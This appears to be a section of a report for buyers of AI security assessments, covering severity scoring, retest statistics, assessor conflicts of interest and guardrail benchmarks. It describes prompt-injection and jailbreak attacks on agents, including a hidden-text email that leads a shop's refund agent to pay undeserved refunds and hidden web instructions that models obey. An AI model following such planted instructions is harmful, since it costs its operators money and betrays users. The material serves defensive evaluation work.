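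CVSS may understate some AI flaws. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examined add-on "skills" for AI agents. Those that exposed data had an average CVSS score of only 1.84, although a language model acting as judge rated them suspicious. The judge may have been wrong, so this shows only that the two methods disagree. CVSS scores can also miss differences between deployments. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) points out that an insider threat gets the same severity whether a company runs a model on its own servers or on someone else's.

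### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to account for what an agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to March 2026. The system starts from a CVSS score and raises it according to the agent's abilities:

AIVSS = (C + (10 − C) × F/10 × T) × M

C is the CVSS score. F is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1, including autonomy, access to tools and memory. T depends on whether anyone has exploited the flaw and is 0.97 by default. M lowers the score to account for defences, and ranges from 1 if they are weak or absent to 0.67 if they are strong.

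Suppose the refund flaw has a CVSS score of 6.9, at the top of the medium band. The shop's agent might score 1 for autonomy, 1 for taking its instructions in ordinary language, and 0.5 on each of five other factors, so F is 4.5. The AIVSS score is then 8.3, which is high. If the assessor decides that the shop has partial defences (M = 0.83), the score falls to 6.9, which is medium. With strong defences, it is 5.5.

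OWASP raises scores because an agent can make an old flaw much worse. A database flaw in a passive reporting tool is dangerous, but an agent with the same flaw might read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor. When the increase is larger than the original score, OWASP advises restricting the agent's tools or autonomy, since a patch alone would do little.

However, the default values push scores upwards. An assessor who never tests the shop's defences is supposed to score them as weak or absent. All ten of OWASP's worked examples are rated high or critical. Three are critical under CVSS alone, and seven are under AIVSS. The score for missing activity logs rises from 5.3 to 8.3, and the score for slowly steering an assistant into giving inaccurate answers rises from 2.1 to 7.1. High scores are to be expected because the examples illustrate serious risks, but none shows how a trivial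 finding would keep a low score. With the factors from the inaccurate-answers example, the formula would give a flaw 6.3 even if its CVSS score were zero.

OWASP says the lower limit on M is provisional and will be adjusted as organisations report their experience. It also tells assessors not to treat a 9.7 as worse than a 9.4, and not to average scores, for example by reporting an "average AIVSS of 8.7".

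### Rubrics for jailbreaks

A buyer may also see severity ratings designed only for jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on four scales: capability gain, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find it. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is 0. Reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it, which guards against a developer playing down a jailbreak but leaves any overestimate in place.

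Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support this effort in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. They complain that developers otherwise grade jailbreaks of their own models by unpublished rubrics, and that a jailbreak one developer rates as most severe might hardly interest another. Developers also have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want public rubrics detailed enough for a specialist to apply, appeals to an independent expert, and eventually grading by an outside organisation. Neither author is disinterested, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers. Still, the shop could reasonably ask the same of its assessors.

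In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a CVSS-style rating of its own. It covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Resilient Cyber had argued that such a framework would be more credible under a body like OWASP than under the companies whose models it rates. (Its author is a founding member of AIVSS.)

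None of these jailbreak rubrics would help the shop much in assessing its refund agent, because a jailbreak's risk depends on what the system can do. Resilient Cyber makes this point and draws a lesson from ordinary software, where the US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS severity scores. CISA now uses a decision tree called SSVC, because a severity score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system is exposed. OWASP is working on a version of SSVC for agents.

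### When nobody knows the consequences yet

An assessor could object that requiring a consequence is too strict, because many consequences are hard to foresee before deployment. If the shop connects its agent to customer records next month, a trick that now produces only odd text could expose addresses. The objection is stronger for developers of general models, who can't know what thousands of customers will build with them.

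This is a good reason to report odd behaviour, but not to give it a high severity. RockCyber, drawing on work by Majumdar and colleagues, says organisations benefit from knowing how a system can fail even if they decide not to fix every problem. OWASP similarly recommends keeping attacks whose risk the operator accepts, in case circumstances change. The shop's assessors could list the odd text as an observation and add that it would become a high-severity finding if the agent gained access to customer records.

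The shop also knows more than a model developer does, and can tell the assessors which tools the agent has today and which ones the shop plans to add. The assessors can prove a consequence without causing real harm, since retrieving a planted record shows that an attacker could retrieve a real one.

RockCyber recommends deciding before the test how severe a finding must be to block a release. A company that decides afterwards will be tempted to move the threshold to meet its launch date.

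### What a repeatable record contains

RockCyber's minimum record consists of the exact input, the system's version and configuration, the full output, the attacker's access and the type of harm. An agent test also needs the number of runs and the state of the tools. For the refund email, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry for the refund email |
|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier's full version name and the date of the test |
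| Settings | Temperature, system prompt, guardrail version |
| Attacker's access | An outside email account and the number of a genuine order |
| Full conversation | The raw email, including hidden text, and every reply |
| Tool state | The order's status beforehand, the agent's permissions, and each tool call with its result |
| Number of runs | 60 runs, each in a fresh session, with 3 refunds |
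| Rule for success | The payment system shows a completed refund |

Tool state is easy to overlook. If the first run refunds an order and nobody resets the order, the tool server may reject every later refund request, and the attack would seem to have stopped working. An agent with memory may also behave differently after reading the same email several times.

The supplier of a rented model may withdraw the version that the assessors tested, and then nobody can repeat the attack exactly. Detailed logs reduce this problem. Help Net Security reports that OWASP, in its guide, expects serious vendors to keep logs that let others replay a multi-step attack. With such logs, the shop's programmers could see which tool call paid the refund and what the tool server had checked, even without the old model.

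### How many clean runs show that a fix worked

Suppose the refund email works 5% of the time, and the programmers respond by adding a warning to the system prompt. The assessors send the email ten more times, see no refunds and mark the finding as fixed. Even if the warning did nothing, each run had a 95% chance of producing no refund, so the fix had about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of passing this retest.

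To rule out a success rate of p with 95% confidence, the assessors need n clean runs, where (1 − p)^n is at most 0.05. For a 5% rate, they need 59 runs, since 0.95^58 is 5.1% and 0.95^59 is 4.8%. For small rates, dividing 3 by the rate gives a good estimate, which here is 60.

| Success rate if the fix did nothing | Chance that ten runs are all clean | Clean runs needed to rule out that rate |
|---|---|---|
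| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

The assessors have to choose a success rate to rule out, but the original test may not have measured the attack's success rate well. If they saw one success in 20 tries, the true rate could be as low as 1%, and 59 clean runs would then be weak evidence of a fix. Those runs also don't show that the attack never works, because a fix that cut the rate from 5% to 1% would have about a 55% chance of passing all 59.

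After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Resilient Cyber says the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation verified that figure. A tester who saw no failures would need 299 attempts to support such a claim.

The calculation assumes that nothing but the fix has changed and that the runs are independent, which requires that the model's replies can vary. The programmers might have blocked only the exact wording of the email, so the assessors should include reworded versions in the retest.

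A fix outside the model is much easier to check. If the shop programs its tool server to pay a refund only after the warehouse has logged the returned item, the assessors can try a few requests with and without a logged return, and read the code that enforces the rule. They won't need 59 runs, because ordinary code should produce the same result for the same request. The report should still mention how often the agent requests an undeserved refund.

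## Independence: assessors that also sell the remedy

Suppose the furniture shop's assessors also sell a guardrail, and their report recommends it as the remedy for the refund email. Programming the tool server to check for a logged return would stop the refunds more reliably, but the assessors would earn nothing from that. They may sincerely believe in the guardrail, but the shop can't tell whether they would have recommended it if another company sold it.

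An assessor is independent if it has no stake in the result that could affect its judgement. Accountants have detailed rules about independence, which their international ethics board divides into two parts (IESBA, 2025). Independence of mind means that nothing compromises the judgement behind a conclusion. Independence in appearance, the only part a client can check, means avoiding circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed outsider to think that judgement was compromised.

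IESBA also lists five kinds of threat to independence, two of which matter most here. A self-interest threat is the risk that a financial or other interest will inappropriately influence someone's judgement. A self-review threat is the risk that someone will fail to evaluate properly the earlier work of their own firm. (The other three are promoting a client's position, growing too sympathetic to a client over a long relationship, and giving in to pressure.)

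### Three kinds of conflict

An assessor that also sells fixes for the problems it finds faces a self-interest threat, because a more alarming report on a client's AI agent makes the client more likely to buy the assessor's guardrail.

If the shop buys the guardrail and the same firm tests the agent again, the firm is reviewing its own product. If the guardrail doesn't work, the firm's staff would have to tell a paying customer so, which gives them a reason to report good results. If the attack success rate falls from 40% to 2%, both figures are suspect, because the firm had a reason to want the first high and the second low. It could also have produced the drop just by blocking the prompts from the first test.

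An assessor may also belong to a company whose product it tests. Suppose the shop rents its language model from a developer that owns the testing firm. A bad result might persuade the shop to switch to a competitor's model, so the developer gains from a mild report. The developer gains from a harsh report if the shop already rents the competitor's model.

How much an assessor's independence matters depends on who will rely on the report. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants requires accountants to be independent when they do audits and other assurance work, but expects only objectivity when they give ordinary advice. Its code doesn't bind security assessors, but the distinction is useful for them too. If only the shop's programmers read the report, they can try each attack themselves and ignore the sales pitch. If the shop gives the report to an insurer or a large business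 customer as evidence that its agent is safe, those readers can't repeat the attacks and have to trust the assessor.

### Testing firms and their new owners

Cisco and Palo Alto Networks each added testing to a larger security business by buying a start-up. Cisco, which sells guardrails, bought Robust Intelligence, whose team ran the DeepSeek R1 test. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, whose products include the Recon testing tool.

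OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo is the most direct example of the ownership problem. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was acquiring the company and would build Promptfoo's automated red teaming into Frontier, its platform for businesses to create and run AI agents. A business could then build an agent on Frontier and test it there with OpenAI's own tool. OpenAI said that teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools.

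To reassure those users, Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* to keep the software open source, continue serving existing customers and support "a diverse range of providers and models". OpenAI also pledged to keep the current licence, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. There is some sign that it has kept this pledge, because in June, while winding down its own evaluation product, OpenAI (2026) recommended Promptfoo to that product's users and still described it as open source.

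These promises are about access, which is only one of a buyer's concerns. The companies didn't say in either announcement who would decide which attacks to develop, or how they would keep OpenAI's sales staff out of that decision. Because the code is open source, anyone can run the same tests on two developers' models and read the scoring rules, so a rule that favoured OpenAI's models would be fairly easy to spot. But if Promptfoo neglected a weakness that happened to be common in OpenAI's models, outsiders would have to discover the weakness some other way before they noticed that tests for it were missing.

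The investor-research site Sacra argues in *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition* that the danger lies in "procurement trust, not product compatibility". Promptfoo still works with models from Anthropic, Google and many others, but a company that uses several suppliers now has a reason to prefer a tester that none of them owns. This is a prediction about buyers' behaviour, and Sacra doesn't claim that Promptfoo's results have changed. Protect AI, one of the alternatives Sacra mentions, may well be neutral between model developers, but it belongs to a large security vendor, so a buyer who worries about being sold a remedy would gain little by switching.

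Promptfoo had also combined tests and defences itself. Sacra reports that the company uses the vulnerabilities found in its scans to create or update policies that block dangerous inputs, outputs and tool calls while a product is running. Promptfoo would therefore have a reason to find problems that its policies can block even if OpenAI didn't own it.

### Does selling guardrails make results more alarming?

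Critics' suspicion of guardrail sellers rests on an argument like this:

1. A company that sells guardrails earns more when its assessments alarm clients.
2. Assessors make many choices that can raise or lower a result.
3. Clients can't check those choices.
4. So assessments by guardrail sellers will tend to exaggerate the danger.

An alarming report can plausibly earn the seller a large sum compared with the price of the assessment. Suppose an assessment costs $20,000 and a year's guardrail contract costs $60,000. If an alarming report raises the chance of a sale from 20% to 50%, it adds $18,000 to the seller's expected revenue, nearly the price of the assessment. Some sellers might charge little for the assessment and treat it as advertising.

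The choice of prompts, number of attempts and judge can each raise the attack success rate without the assessor saying anything false, and an assessor could make all three choices in good faith.

Clients can sometimes check an assessor's findings. The furniture shop's staff would probably notice an inflated finding if they read the replies and looked at the payment records, but they are much less likely to notice that a test was never run.

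That gives a biased seller a better opportunity in choosing the scope than in scoring the findings. A report full of jailbreaks makes a guardrail look like the obvious purchase, while one focused on the tool server would mostly give the shop's programmers work to do. A seller could therefore mislead the shop with entirely accurate findings by looking only for problems its product addresses.

Selling the remedy gives an assessor an incentive to skew its findings, but neither that incentive nor the acquisitions show that assessors do so. To test for bias, researchers could give the same product, with the same known flaws, to several guardrail sellers and several firms that sell only testing, then compare which flaws each group missed and which it overrated.

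Cisco sells guardrails, so it had an obvious interest in an alarming figure when it tested DeepSeek's R1. But DeepSeek, which had the opposite interest, also found R1 weak in its own tests. Cisco's interest is a reason to check its result against somebody else's, but it isn't enough to reject the result.

### Reasons to go easy on the client

An assessor also wants the client to come back. If a harsh report lowers the chance that the client will order next year's $20,000 assessment from 80% to 50%, the assessor loses an average of $6,000 in revenue. This gives assessors a financial reason to write mild reports, and it may be the main one for a firm with no guardrail to sell.

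Clients often have good reasons to want a mild report too. A company that needs to satisfy a business customer would like to hand over a short list of minor findings. A long list could also hurt it in court. The law firm Cooley warns in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) that findings from audits of AI developers may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits.

The market for SOC 2 reports is the closest parallel. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's examination of how a company such as a cloud provider protects its customers' data, and business customers often insist on one before signing a contract. Software vendors now collect much of the evidence automatically, promise a result in weeks or even hours, and refer clients to accounting firms that sign the reports. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, Terry O'Brien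 of the audit firm Schellman complains that any five reports from some firms are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo".

O'Brien competes with those firms, and the software vendors reply that their tools make the examinations cheaper and more efficient. But the AICPA, the US professional body for accountants, considered the problem serious enough to change how it checks members' work. In a May 2026 alert, described in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, it warned the accountants who review other firms that looking at a single SOC 2 file often isn't enough. If they see warning signs such as unreasonably short timelines, they may compare about five examinations from the same firm, looking for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Examinations that aren't tailored to the client's own risks don't meet professional standards.

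In March 2026, an anonymous former client writing as DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the compliance start-up Delve had produced fake evidence and written auditors' conclusions for them. *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper The Tech, reported that Delve's founders denied the allegations and called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign". The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which one of the founders described as parting ways. The article does not establish whether the allegations are true.

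None of these reports was an AI security assessment, so they can't show how common templates or fabrication are among AI assessors. But they show that a conflict of interest can produce reports that are too favorable. Most SOC 2 clients want a clean report and don't much mind how they get it. If large companies start to demand AI security reports from every supplier, some suppliers will treat those reports the same way.

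A firm that sells only testing also has a commercial interest, because clients who doubt their guardrails order more tests. Mindgard, a testing company, has criticised guardrail sellers' benchmarks, and it stands to gain from that criticism just as the sellers stand to gain from their benchmarks.

### Expertise and disclosure

The best defence of firms that both assess AI systems and sell guardrails is that people who build guardrails know a lot about attacks. They see which attempts get past their filters in real products, and can add those attempts to their tests. A combined firm may also fix problems faster. If its assessor finds on Monday that the shop's agent obeys white text in emails, the firm may be able to block the trick by Tuesday. A client with a separate tester and supplier might wait weeks while the two firms argue about whose problem it is.

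These advantages may outweigh the conflict when the shop mostly wants to find and fix problems. They matter much less when the shop wants to know whether the guardrail works. A firm can learn from attacks on its customers and build a better filter, but another firm can still do the final test.

Disclosure doesn't fully protect a small shop, though a seller might also argue that it's enough. If the report states on its first page that the assessor sells guardrails, the shop knows to be skeptical of the recommendation, but not how skeptical to be. A company with its own security team can work that out by repeating some of the tests. Without that check, a small shop may ignore a serious warning or buy a product it doesn't need.

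IESBA is stricter, requiring an accountant who faces an unacceptable threat to objectivity to remove its cause, apply a safeguard that reduces it to an acceptable level, or turn down the work. Disclosure would count as a safeguard only if it reduced the threat that far. It might do so for a test that the shop's programmers will check line by line, but if the shop plans to show the report to its insurer, a line of small print about the assessor's other products probably wouldn't satisfy the reasonable outsider IESBA has in mind.

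### The audit rule in Illinois

Illinois went beyond disclosure in early July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315. According to DLA Piper (2026), the law made Illinois the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models. From January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The rule covers a small group of companies: those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

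The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. It must also describe its methods and list any conflicts of interest among the people who worked on the audit. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A first violation can cost a developer up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

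The rule deals with some conflicts much more clearly than others.

| Conflict | Treatment in the Illinois text |
|---|---|
| The developer owns a stake in the auditor, or the reverse | Forbidden |
| The auditor earns more for a favourable result | Forbidden |
| A member of the audit team has a conflict of interest | The auditor must list it in the report |
| The auditor sells guardrails or advice to the developer | Not mentioned; may or may not count as a financial interest |
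| The auditor checks its own firm's earlier work | Not mentioned |
| The auditor belongs to a rival developer | Not mentioned |
| The auditor hopes for next year's contract | Allowed |

The bill doesn't define "financial interest", so regulators or courts may have to decide whether a guardrail contract counts. It requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which could make accountants' rules on self-review apply. But the developer chooses and pays its auditor, and the audit provisions don't require it to change auditors periodically.

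The audit is also narrow in scope. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, such as publishing a safety framework and following it, but nobody has to attack the model. A developer that accurately described its precautions and carried them out could pass even if its model were still easy to jailbreak.

Independence and expertise may also be hard to find in the same firm. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified candidates at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and technical specialists may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. It suggests that developers consider firms from related fields, including those that do SOC 2 work. Given the AICPA's trouble with SOC 2 reports, a developer that does so should look closely at how the firm does its existing work.

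The law covers neither the furniture shop nor the firms that assess products like its refund agent, but the shop could write similar terms into a contract. It could agree a fixed fee and refuse any offer to deduct that fee from the price of a guardrail. It could ask the assessor to list the products it sells and, for each finding, to name the cheapest fix that doesn't require buying one. If the shop then buys the assessor's guardrail, it could pay a different firm to test whether the refund email still works.

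## Detection rates: guardrail sellers' figures and outside tests

A firm can sell an assessment and a guardrail together. It tests the furniture shop's agent, installs the guardrail, reruns the same prompts and reports how far the attack success rate (ASR) has fallen. The drop depends mostly on the guardrail's detection rate, the share of attacks it flags. Many sellers also publish their own benchmarks, which show higher detection rates for their guardrails than for their rivals'.

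### The before-and-after retest

An invented example shows how a retest can mislead. Suppose 800 of an assessor's 1,000 prompts succeed against the shop's agent, for an ASR of 80%. The seller's engineers study those 800 and adjust the guardrail until it blocks 770 of them. Only 30 prompts succeed in the retest, so the ASR falls to 3%. Then another firm writes 1,000 new attacks that don't look much like the old ones, and 800 of them would succeed against the unprotected agent. The guardrail blocks only 240 of those 800, so 560 get through and the ASR on new attacks is 56%.

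The seller could truthfully report a fall from 80% to 3%, but the shop wants to know about next month's attackers, and 56% is a much better guide to those. This can happen without anyone cheating, because lists of attack prompts circulate publicly and a guardrail's developers may have trained it on the assessor's prompts long before the assessment. A retest with the same prompts is still worth running, if only to check that the guardrail is connected properly.

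LatticeFlow AI has published a more complete method for before-and-after tests. It scores a system's safety with and without the guardrail, and includes a "quality of service" score that falls when the guardrail blocks harmless prompts. A seller who reports only the drop in attack success rate leaves out the effect on harmless prompts, and a guardrail can achieve any drop if it blocks enough prompts.

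### False alarms

A guardrail that blocks every message detects 100% of attacks. Wavestone's *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions* found that two products, Guardrails AI and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, did this at their default settings. A third, LLM Guard, let every prompt through. A detection rate is therefore useful only alongside the guardrail's false-positive rate on harmless messages.

Even a low false-positive rate can be a problem, because attacks are rare. If the shop's agent gets 2,000 messages a day and two are attacks, a guardrail with a 95% detection rate and a 2% false-positive rate will catch both attacks on about nine days in ten. It will also block about 40 messages from honest customers every day. The shop might accept this if a blocked message goes to a clerk, but probably not if the customer just sees an error.

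Many benchmarks combine the two kinds of error in one number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For a guardrail, recall is the detection rate. Filters with nearly the same F1 can perform very differently. *Alice AI Security Benchmark Report Summary* (Johnston, 2025) gives results from Alice, a guardrail seller. A filter from deepset had an F1 of 55.8%, and one from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an F1 of 56.1%. Deepset's filter caught 95.5% of attacks but also flagged 77% of harmless prompts, which would make the shop's agent useless. AWS's filter flagged only 9.8% of harmless prompts but missed more than half of the attacks.

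F1 also depends on what share of the test prompts are attacks. A filter that blocks everything scores 67% if half of the prompts are attacks, but only 0.2% if one in 1,000 is, as at the shop.

### Sellers' benchmarks

Sellers usually win their own benchmarks. In July 2026, NeuralTrust tested its jailbreak filter against two rivals on 21,600 prompts, half of them attacks, in nine languages. Alice's test used more than 28,000 prompts in 13 languages. Lakera's PINT benchmark (2024) has 3,007 English inputs, which the company keeps private so that developers can't tune their filters to them. In its *AI Guardrails Index*, Guardrails AI calls its own product the "top performer" on jailbreaks. According to *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), the index covers 24 systems in six categories, and the company's products lead most categories.

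Two consultancies ran similar comparisons that included no product of their own. *Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, 2026) describes a test by the AI consultancy ML6 on about 80,000 Dutch prompts, 63% of them harmless. Wavestone used a public set of prompts, about a third of them malicious. The table shows how two rival products, from AWS and Microsoft's Azure, did in each test.

| Test | What the tester sells | Who came first | AWS | Azure |
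|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralTrust | Guardrails | NeuralTrust, 94.7% | 85.1% | 49.6% |
| Johnston (Alice) | Guardrails | Alice, 85.7% | 56.1% | 41.2% |
| Lakera | Guardrails | Lakera, 98.1% | 92.8% | 84.3% |
| Guardrails AI | Guardrails | Guardrails AI (jailbreaks) | – | – |
| Sendín (ML6) | Consulting | Cisco, 84.5% | 45.3% | 70.0% |
| Wavestone | Consulting | AWS, Azure and Google among the best | Over 80% | Over 80% |

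The percentages are F1 scores, except for Lakera's, which uses a score of its own.

AWS's results range from 45.3% to 92.8%. The lowest figure comes from a consultancy and the highest from a direct competitor, the opposite of what we would expect if sellers' bias caused the spread. Sendín's biography mentions work with Cisco, whose product won ML6's test, but that wouldn't explain why AWS did so much worse than Azure. The tests differ in several ways that could produce this spread without bias.

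Language is probably the most important reason AWS's results differ between tests. In Alice's test, AWS's filter had an F1 of 38.2% on French prompts, 22.9% on Dutch and 1.1% on Chinese. ML6 tested only Dutch and Lakera only English, which may explain much of the gap between their figures. Each result is more relevant to shops whose customers use the language tested.

A filter's score also depends on its settings. AWS's filter assigns each prompt a confidence level, and the operator chooses the level at which to block. NeuralTrust's F1 figure of 85.1% counts even low-confidence detections. If the operator blocked only high-confidence ones, the F1 would fall to 61.9% on the same prompts.

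"Azure" doesn't always refer to the same product, either. NeuralTrust tested Azure's jailbreak filter, Prompt Shields, alone, and it caught 33% of attacks. ML6 combined it with Azure's content filter and caught 63.8%, though on different prompts. F1 can also give odd results. In NeuralTrust's test, Prompt Shields scored 49.6%, well below the 67% for blocking everything, even though it flagged almost no harmless prompts.

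The mix of attacks in a test can decide which product wins and by how much. NeuralTrust's filter beat AWS's 99% to 98% on attempts to extract a system prompt, and 75% to 40% on fragmentary, template-like attacks. A test with more template-like attacks would show a larger lead. NeuralTrust built the test around its own categories of attack and acknowledges a "home-field advantage".

NeuralTrust has less support for its claim of an 18-percentage-point lead over AWS "at matched false-positive rates". Its own table gives false-positive rates of 2.3% for its filter and 0.0% for AWS's, or about 250 false alarms versus almost none on the test's 10,800 harmless prompts. AWS's filter had no more sensitive setting, so NeuralTrust could have matched the rates only by making its own filter less sensitive.

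Some advantages are hard to notice even for a careful tester. Waibl and colleagues used a Mistral model to write some of the prompts for their benchmark, and a small Mistral model then came first by a wide margin, detecting 97%. They suspected that it was detecting the writing style of Mistral models. After they had another model paraphrase those prompts, the small Mistral model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. A guardrail company could accidentally give itself a similar advantage by generating its test prompts with the same tools as its training prompts.

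Training a filter on the test data produces a larger gap. *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, part of Mozilla.ai's documentation for its guardrail software, cites a deepset filter that scored an F1 of 91% on a dataset deepset had also used for training. The same filter scored 57.7% on Lakera's private set. The two scores use different metrics, but that probably isn't enough to explain a gap that large. Mozilla.ai's software ranks two scores together only if they share the same dataset version, labels, metric, threshold policy and testing code. Under that rule, no two rows of the table above are comparable.

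It is still suspicious that four sellers came first on their own tests. Fiddler AI's *2025 benchmarks report* adds a fifth, rating Fiddler's guardrails the most secure and AWS's and Azure's "middle of the pack". But selective publication could explain much of this, because a company whose product came fourth would have little reason to publish the result. A seller can also win a test that someone else designed. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, which IBM chose to publish, reports that its models took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, a benchmark built by researchers at the European Commission.

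### Outside tests: BELLS and BELLS-O

Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tested five specialised filters in early 2025. One was Lakera Guard, and the others were open-source tools from NVIDIA, Meta, Protect AI and WhyLabs. The team compared them with general chat models that it simply asked whether each prompt was harmful. Its benchmark, BELLS, has 990 plain prompts, a third of them harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreaks. A filter's score is

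BELLS score = ¼ × (jailbreaks detected) + ¼ × (plain harmful prompts detected) + ½ × (1 − false-positive rate)

A filter that blocks either everything or nothing scores 0.5. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.926. The best specialised filter, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820 and wrongly flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.5% for GPT-4. Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that none of the five was good enough for high-stakes use.

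The test was harsh on LLM Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard, which are mainly meant to spot jailbreaks, because half of the detection score came from plain questions such as how to build a bomb. LLM Guard caught none of these questions in nine of 11 categories of harm. Mariaccia and colleagues reply that operators have to deal with plain harmful requests too, and that sellers should be clearer about what their filters are for. That is a good reason not to rely on LLM Guard alone, but it doesn't show that LLM Guard is bad at spotting jailbreaks. GPT-4 had also helped to label the prompts, which may have given it a slight advantage.

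A year later, Waibl and colleagues published BELLS-O, which covers 33 systems from 17 developers. Mariaccia worked on both benchmarks, and no one on the BELLS-O team sells guardrails. The BELLS-O results depend heavily on the task.

| Task | Filter | Detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | Qwen3Guard 8B (specialised) | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Plain harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b (general) | 93.5% | 0.3% |
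| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard (specialised) | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.2 (general) | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| Prompt injection | Lakera Guard (specialised) | 95.6% | 14.4% |
| Prompt injection | PIGuard (specialised) | 92.1% | 0.3% |

In content moderation tests, the best specialised filters detected 93% to 96% of harmful requests or replies. The best general models did about as well, but specialised filters were typically about five times faster. On jailbreaks, general models had the higher median detection rate on three of four datasets. They also had a lower median false-positive rate, at 14.2% against 50.4% for specialised filters. No general model detected more than 69.2% of prompt injections, but this comparison is a little unfair because Waibl and colleagues had asked the general models to look for harm, and an injection can be harmless, such as a hidden instruction to reply in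 emoji.

Lakera's 81.9% is the share of harmless prompts its filter flagged in the jailbreak test, where those prompts were written in the style of a jailbreak, such as an ordinary question in code. Waibl and colleagues count blocking one as an error because the person wants nothing harmful. A seller could reply that customers rarely write honest questions in code, and that a jailbreak detector is supposed to flag the disguise. The seller would mostly be right about the furniture shop, but Waibl and colleagues' definition makes more sense for a website where programmers paste in strange text all day. Either way, the figure doesn't mean that the filter would block four in five ordinary customers. In the first BELLS, it wrongly flagged 10.1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

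A change in method may explain part of guardrails' apparent rise from unfit to excellent in the year between the two benchmarks, although newer filters such as Qwen3Guard are probably better than the five that Mariaccia and colleagues tested. BELLS combined all the tasks in one score, while BELLS-O reports them separately and runs each specialised filter only on its main task. Under the new rules, LLM Guard's failure on plain questions would not have counted against it. BELLS also left disguised harmless prompts out of its false-positive rate. The jailbreak results are mostly consistent across the two benchmarks, with general models offering a better balance of detection and false alarms. The results differ on content moderation, where a small specialised filter can now match a large general model.

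BELLS-O includes no agents, no real customer traffic and no attacks spread over several messages, and its jailbreak results come from a single run. Its prompts are fixed, so no attacker can see what the filter blocked and try something else.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack changes in response to the defence. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes. The team, from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities, tested its own filter for agents that browse the web. The test pages contained hidden instructions, most of which had appeared on real websites. An agent tried to complete 1,024 tasks on these pages, with and without the filter. An automated attacker could revise the instructions after each failed attempt, up to 64 attempts in all.

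| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, original instructions | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack success within 8 tries | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack success within 64 tries | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The filter blocked 94.5% of the original attack pages, but it cut the success rate of an attacker with 64 tries by only about a tenth. It also flagged 6.9% of clean pages, and the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks as a result.

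Even on the original attacks, the filter helped less than its detection rate suggests. If it had caught successful and unsuccessful attacks equally often, the attack success rate should have fallen from 4.0% to about 0.2%, but it fell only to 1.4%. The attacks that worked may have been harder to detect than the rest. Some attackers also want only to disrupt a task, which blocking a page can do. Chance may have played some part too, since there were only about 41 successes before and 14 after.

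A seller could fairly object that 64 tries is a lot and that real attackers don't get such detailed feedback. The filter's benefit was about twice as large within 8 tries as within 64, so it is more useful to an operator who notices repeated failures and locks the attacker out. The filter also raised the average number of tries from 9.7 to 17, counting attacks that never succeeded as 64 tries. The disappointing result is more credible because Chen and colleagues had an interest in making the product look good.

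They also found that in 74% of the cases where a model followed a hidden instruction, the same model recognised the page as an attack when asked separately. A model that can recognise an attack may still obey it while working on a task, so it can help to check the page separately first.

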